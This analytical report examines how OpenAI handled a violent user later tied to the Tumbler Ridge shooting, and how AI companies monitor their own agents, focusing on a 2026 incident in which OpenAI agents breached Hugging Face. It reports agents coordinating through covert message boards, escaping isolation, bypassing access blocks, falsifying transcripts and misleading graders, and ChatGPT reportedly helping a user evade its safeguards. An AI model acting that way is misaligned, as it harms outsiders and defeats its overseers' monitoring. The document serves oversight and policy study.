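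Finally, a chatbot company may have contributed to the danger it detects. *Mother Jones* reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid its own safeguards. Two months later, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI had a stronger obligation to warn others than a stranger who overhears a threat, whatever the law requires, because its product had helped her prepare.

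### The case for restraint

People write about violence to ChatGPT for many reasons, such as asking about the news, writing fiction, describing their fears or venting their anger. Because attackers are so rare, even careful reviewers will usually flag more harmless people than attackers. This is why Kevin Leyton-Brown's warning about stricter reporting matters.

Wrongly reporting someone to the police can do serious harm. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that over-enforcement could have unintended consequences, such as distressing a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced. Its legal team also argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed inside the company. A commercial interest in keeping users' trust may have influenced that position, but the argument is sound. Someone with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they don't dare tell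 anyone else. If users expect their words to reach the police, some will stop writing them, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to steer them towards help.

A global company also has to decide which countries' police to call. A low threshold for reporting users may be acceptable in Canada but dangerous in a country where police torture suspects or treat political anger as terrorism. OpenAI cannot easily find out what happens to someone after a referral, so it may never learn that it has caused such harm.

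The events at Tumbler Ridge also support restraint. Officers had visited the family's home repeatedly and the attack still took place, so another visit might not have prevented it. In the rule for acting on an alarm, p × e × L > C, the previous visits suggest that e, the chance that acting prevents the harm, was fairly low, though not necessarily zero. The officers on those visits did not have access to the conversations, and a report of detailed gun violence could have changed what they asked or searched for.

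The teenager in the Texas case has reportedly committed no violence that employees know of, but this has not settled the dispute. If one in 20 users like him would attack a school, not calling the police would look right afterwards in 19 cases out of 20. Most people would still consider a 5% chance of a school shooting a good reason to call.

The arguments for restraint are strongest against automatic referrals by software, where the evidence is thin and the number of innocent people is very large. They are much weaker once trained staff have read a conversation in context and banned the user for violence, even if they still disagree about the danger. Few cases reach that stage, and the police can check their own records before visiting anyone. OpenAI's change of practice therefore seems reasonable as far as outsiders can judge, but its referral total is not enough to show whether it now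 refers too many users.

### What privacy law permits

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars providers of communication and remote computing services to the public from disclosing the content of users' messages. An exception allows but does not oblige a provider to disclose content to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This wording is close to OpenAI's own threshold, which may be one reason the company insisted on imminence.

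The Act may not cover chatbots, because Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. In December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in California, ruled on OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Her ruling concerned court records, not police referrals, but if other courts agree, the Act will be less of an obstacle to a company that wants to report a user.

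Canada's federal privacy statute for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has two relevant exceptions to its consent requirement. A company may disclose personal information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must then inform the user in writing without delay. A company may also report information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed or is about to commit. The second exception does not require an emergency, but a vague worry about a future offence is not enough.

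These statutes therefore allow a company in either country to report a user it reasonably considers dangerous, but do not require it to. OpenAI cited its own threshold, not a legal prohibition, to explain why it did not report the user in 2025. Jung writes that an account can fall below a company's internal threshold and still trigger a legal duty, since a court may decide that the threshold was too high. He adds that reporting also carries a risk under Korean law, because the company may have to prove that the danger was urgent enough to justify the disclosure.

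The police can also request user data. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from July to December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. These requests help only if officers already suspect someone and think to ask a chatbot company.

### Thirty-eight lawsuits

Victims and their families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in California in April 2026, and students, staff and others who lived through the attack filed 30 more in September. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. Theirs was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province and the board want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, health care and a replacement school, and want the court to order changes in how the company handles violent conversations.

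The claim about the missing referral relies on *Tarasoff*, the Californian ruling on a therapist's duty when a patient threatens someone. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. The comparison has some force because ChatGPT invites people to confide in it and OpenAI pays staff to assess the danger. But a therapist knows the patient and has professional standards for judging risk, while OpenAI's reviewers know only what a user types. *Tarasoff* also concerned a victim whom the therapist could identify, and the public evidence does not yet show whether Van Rootselaar named anyone.

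Two other claims avoid part of that difficulty. The plaintiffs' negligent undertaking claim is that OpenAI publicly took on detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly. They would probably have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do this. Their negligent entrustment claim is that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse. That claim depends on the second account, and on whether a court will treat a chatbot like a car or a gun that its owner should not have lent. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because it accepted and reinforced violent thinking. If that claim succeeds, OpenAI could be liable even if its decision about the police was reasonable.

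By late September, OpenAI had not responded to the merits of any of the cases, which it wants courts in British Columbia to hear. The province opposes moving them because the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). In October, eight US state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*).

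Access to the evidence is also in dispute. In September, the province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, Corley ordered the parties to file largely unredacted complaints, including the conversations they quote, on the public record by 8 December. The parties may redact one name and any instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation as a reason for secrecy, but that no Canadian authority had formally requested secrecy.

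British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have good legal grounds for each objection, but together the objections have delayed outside scrutiny of a decision that only its staff have been able to examine in full.

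### Proposed reporting duties in Canada

In February 2026 Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. Solomon pointed to privacy and online harms laws that the federal government was already preparing. After OpenAI's letter he objected that the company had given no detailed plan for carrying out its promises. British Columbia's attorney general proposed changes to the Criminal Code to make people accountable for what AI systems do. After her party lost power, she left office in November and asked the incoming Conservative premier to continue the lawsuit and the campaign for new federal law. A change of policy could end the province's suit but would not affect the families' cases.

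If Parliament required AI companies to report dangerous users but fined them only for missing attackers, the companies would have the same reason as banks to report almost anyone. A better law could require a company to review serious cases by a deadline, consult an expert, record its decision and report users who meet a published standard. It could also protect decisions made this way in good faith. An inspector would need access to the cases a company decided not to report, since plaintiffs can otherwise see them only after somebody has died.

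### Alerts to parents and pauses

A company can respond to a worrying conversation without involving the police. OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025, a few months after it banned Van Rootselaar. Parents who link their account to their teenager's cannot read the conversations but can receive alerts. OpenAI sends these when reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or behaviour that may indicate an eating disorder, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

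In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, reported that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when test conversations turned to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The findings do not show how well alerts about violence work, but they do show that OpenAI can promise a response and fail to deliver it in time, even to parents who have asked for warnings.

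An alert to a parent usually does less harm than a police visit, so weaker evidence can justify it. But some parents never link their accounts, some are violent themselves, and some may be the user's target. Van Rootselaar's mother was among the first people she killed. A warning might have helped the mother get help or protect herself, but it might also have set off a confrontation. Reviewers need to consider who lives with the user before choosing whom to tell.

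The safeguards OpenAI announced on 30 October add steps before a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI is also working on alerting parents to these pauses. For all users, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

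These measures act earlier and more gently than a ban, and they reduce the help that an attacker might get. But a pause does not warn a possible victim. If the software ends a chat and no reviewer reads it, OpenAI may also lose the evidence that would have justified a referral. The company should therefore flag users whose chats are repeatedly paused to a human reviewer, who can look at all their recent conversations together.

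### Community Safety Report and blind reviews

OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The first edition will cover the second half of 2026, so it will not cover the decision of June 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that it will explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to safety problems, with anonymised examples and relevant data. OpenAI will choose the examples.

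Readers should look for the number of cases at each stage: flagged, read by a person, banned for violence, investigated in depth and referred. The difference between bans and referrals matters most, because it counts the people OpenAI considered dangerous enough to ban but not to report. The company should also publish the time from first flag to referral, including the slowest cases, and break referrals down by country. For a sample of referrals, it could ask the police whether the information was new to them, whether they acted on it and whether the danger was real.

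An outside auditor could test the threshold by giving old cases to reviewers who do not know the outcomes. The set should include the roughly 10 cases from the 2025 meeting, some that OpenAI referred and many harmless ones. If reviewers split evenly on whether to refer or dismiss a conversation, the criteria are too vague to produce consistent decisions. The auditor should then read the file for each real case. Jung recommends that companies preserve the grounds for a decision and the chain of approval in a form that nobody can alter.

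Bans need a separate test. An auditor can create a fictional user, have OpenAI's staff ban the account for violent conversations, and then open another account with a similar name, device or writing style. The test measures how long the company takes to link the two accounts, and whether the reviewer who sees the new account also sees the old conversations. When a banned user returns, the company can decide again whether to make a referral, this time with more evidence.

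## Monitoring AI agents inside the companies that build them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. A company that monitors its own agents has fewer reasons to hesitate than one that reads its users' conversations. It can stop an agent without asking anybody, and a false alarm does not lead to police being sent to an innocent person. Yet OpenAI staff investigated an alert about the company's agents during a test and let the test continue. Two weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during the same kind of test.

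### Logs and live monitoring

Developers log an agent's work in a transcript, which typically contains the agent's commands, their results, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts) and its final answer. Security tools separately record network connections and the use of passwords and other credentials.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of monitoring for AI systems in public use. Automated filters screen text as it passes in and out, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically review stored logs. A check must run before an action to prevent it, so a later review can at best prevent further actions.

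OpenAI offers a preventive check in Codex, its coding product. A second model reviews any command that needs extra permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI left this check and other safeguards out of the July tests to measure the models' full abilities. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it later examined. Whether the check is practical also depends on how many harmless actions it flags.

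The agents worked fast enough that it mattered how often someone read the logs. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July they first extracted confidential settings from a Hugging Face server. Within 26 minutes they had shared credentials from it with other agents, and after eleven and a half hours they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Someone who read the logs every few hours could have prevented the agents from running those commands, but probably not from sharing the credentials.

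The transcripts contained plain evidence of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." But OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on agents that helped its staff write code, not on research tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

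### Two months of signals

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May some had also reached the internet from environments that were supposed to block it. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled the next security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

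On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The staff may have held back because the agents' task was to hack, so a network scan could look like part of the test, much as the blip at Opana looked like friendly bombers. But they had also found agents communicating in an environment designed to isolate them. The regime's own purpose called for action on that finding, so the decision left a response gap. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further, describing several warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals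 could have led to an earlier response.

Stopping a test usually costs much less than a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stop costs $50,000, a breach causes $10 million in damage, and stopping prevents the breach half the time. By the rule for acting on an alarm, the stop is justified if the chance of a breach exceeds 1%. Staff who have confirmed that agents are outside their assigned limits would find it hard to estimate the chance at less than 1%.

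The next alert did lead to action. Heavy use by the agents crashed the package service on 4 July, and the next day staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, closed the known route into it and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again early on 8 July. OpenAI had repaired the service without recognising that its agents were coordinating.

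OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from the restart until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. For the attack itself, the failure was therefore in detection, because nobody was reading the transcripts that recorded it.

On 19 July an alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The damage grew during the delay, although five and a half hours would be a respectable time for many investigations.

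An outside investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not the handling of the alerts. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. The company could redact non-public information, but they state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

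They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter records of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Until that is clear, a careful investigator would compare transcripts with network logs that the agents can't write to.

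### When companies knew and whom they told

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | First known action | When those affected learnt of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Began stopping tests on 19 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI told it the likely source on 20 July |
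| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Told the government | 10 September |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | Paused some tests and training | Public disclosure on 30 July |

The Medicare case began with an agent researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the agent bypassed repeated blocks, entered non-public parts of a statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The Australian government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took at least 44 of those days to detect it and another 10 to 40 to tell the government, whereas it contacted Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection. OpenAI may have spent some of the delay checking what the agent had done,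 but a provisional warning would have let the government start its own checks.

Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests. Whether this was a failure to respond depends on when staff first saw signs of the breaches. They failed to respond if they saw signs in April and carried on, but if Anthropic found the breaches only by going back through old logs, it had no alert to act on at the time. Companies should therefore publish the date of the first internal signal as well as the date of the event.

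Sometimes outsiders noticed the problem first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but they had no control over the agents, one of which posted a workaround on a backup page. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so a well-publicised address for reports about its agents might have led the moderators to warn the company before the July attack.

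Other investigators found more than 10 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used to communicate, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. OpenAI may have known about these sites without disclosing them, so their number is weak evidence about its monitoring.

Government testers, who have no commercial reason to keep tests running, have had similar trouble. According to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

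### Pauses that delayed models

Some detections in 2026 led AI companies to halt or delay major work. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

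These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, so it is hard to argue that they never act on what they find. But the pauses came after agents had harmed outsiders, and in OpenAI's case after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident publicly. They show that a company will respond to a breach, but not whether it will respond to warning signs before one.

In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot. It then paused training, tests and other tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that account is right, a problem found in testing changed a release decision, which is the purpose of such tests. OpenAI still decides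 for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume the paused work.

OpenAI has also changed its rule for alerts, and the most severe ones now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, doubt had been a reason to continue. OpenAI was also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of the first sign, so a pause could come an hour after that sign. On 11 July, a pause after an hour would have been too late to keep the first Hugging Face credentials off the message board, but early enough to prevent most of what followed.

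### Promises in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Most set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model crosses one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

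No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate. Four reached that figure:

| Company | Promise in the version assessed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at critical thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw a released one as a last resort | Weaker wording on release decisions; the company has since dropped the pledge to pause |
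| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the threat |
| xAI | "May" temporarily shut down the system | Leaves the decision open, and only for risks it finds "material and unjustifiable" |

The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may ignore a precise framework or act promptly despite a vague one. Scoring also involves judgement, and a young industry will naturally do badly against standards from aviation. The wording still matters to anyone who wants to predict what a company will do or check later whether it kept its commitments.

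In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone makes little sense while others carry on. The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed already contained a milder form of this reasoning. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

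The argument is sound for one company considered alone, because a second model with a dangerous capability may add little risk if a rival's model already provides it. The condition creates a problem when every company adopts it. If three developers are level and each will pause only if it is well ahead, none of them pauses, although all three might prefer that everyone did. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable revision from a retreat if the company publishes no record of its changes.

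Anthropic's pauses later in 2026 show that a company can pause without having promised to. But dropping the promise makes pauses harder to predict, because regulators, customers and the company's own staff can no longer cite a written requirement to pause.

### Reporting laws

The three main laws on AI incidents differ in what a company must report and how quickly. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the definitions.

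| Law | What it covers | Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, by adopting California's definition | 72 hours | Report |
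| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Report, investigate and take corrective action |

Only the European rule requires companies to fix the problem as well as report it. California adds some pressure because it can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own published framework, but lawyers do not yet know what would count as a violation. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

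The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, and it may fall outside all three laws. California's clause on deception applies only if a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents did try to mislead the automated graders, but a lawyer could dispute whether the incident met any other part of that definition. European reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The May message board, the most useful early sign, would have been even harder to fit under any of these laws.

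*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that deadlines counted in days are also slow for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A government would have needed the information within hours to warn other possible victims, and a report on day 15 would mainly help it learn for next time. That is a legitimate purpose, but a law meant to help governments learn should cover near misses, which Article 73 leaves out.

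### Who finds AI incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to detect incidents without help from the companies. They collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on the social network X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not share. Many were milder, such as an agent ignoring an instruction. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. More people using agents could explain part of the difference. The researchers found that nobody was monitoring such incidents across all companies' models, so a government that wanted to respond would have had no regular source of alerts.

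*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that organisations had detected only 24 through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the other 456. Of the 24 incidents detected internally, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the EU's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

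The database collects public failures, so it seldom includes problems that companies find and fix quietly. The 5% therefore doesn't estimate how often companies detect their own incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a very different figure from Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people had reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Automated monitors presumably caught most of the rest. That figure has its own bias because those incidents were operational faults recorded by the provider.

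The comparison of compliance rates is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance with the monitoring duty from keywords in the incident reports and from how each incident came to light, so incidents that internal monitoring had detected were bound to score well. They warn that the group of 24 is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the law in 2024, so the duty did not yet exist.

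More encouragingly, reports mentioned a recall, suspension or removal of the system in 57.5% of the incidents in their data. Most of these actions came after the harm and under outside pressure, which fits the sequence of events at OpenAI in July.

### Stopping a run and starting it again

An auditor should first list every place where a company's agents run, including training and internal tests, and note which monitor covers each place and whether that monitor can stop an action or only record it. The list should also show who may stop a run at night. That person should be independent of the team that wants the results and have a switch that works without further approval. The auditor could also plant a harmless message on an internal service, like those agents left in May, to see how long the company takes to notice it and whether anyone reports it.

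Restarts need as much attention as stops. OpenAI resumed its tests three days after the July crash, when the people in charge had still not received another team's observations from May. Before a restart, someone should search for every earlier report about the same agents or service and sign a statement of what caused the problem. If the cause is still unknown, the test can restart with fewer agents and no shared services.

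Companies can also more closely watch the agents most likely to misbehave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have identified these tasks before the attack and limited how long an agent kept trying.

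Investigators need both access to the company and independence from it. All 12 frameworks scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. These would cover the safeguards in use, the agents' reasoning and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings first. Investigators should also examine how staff handled every earlier alert, which the July investigation did not cover.
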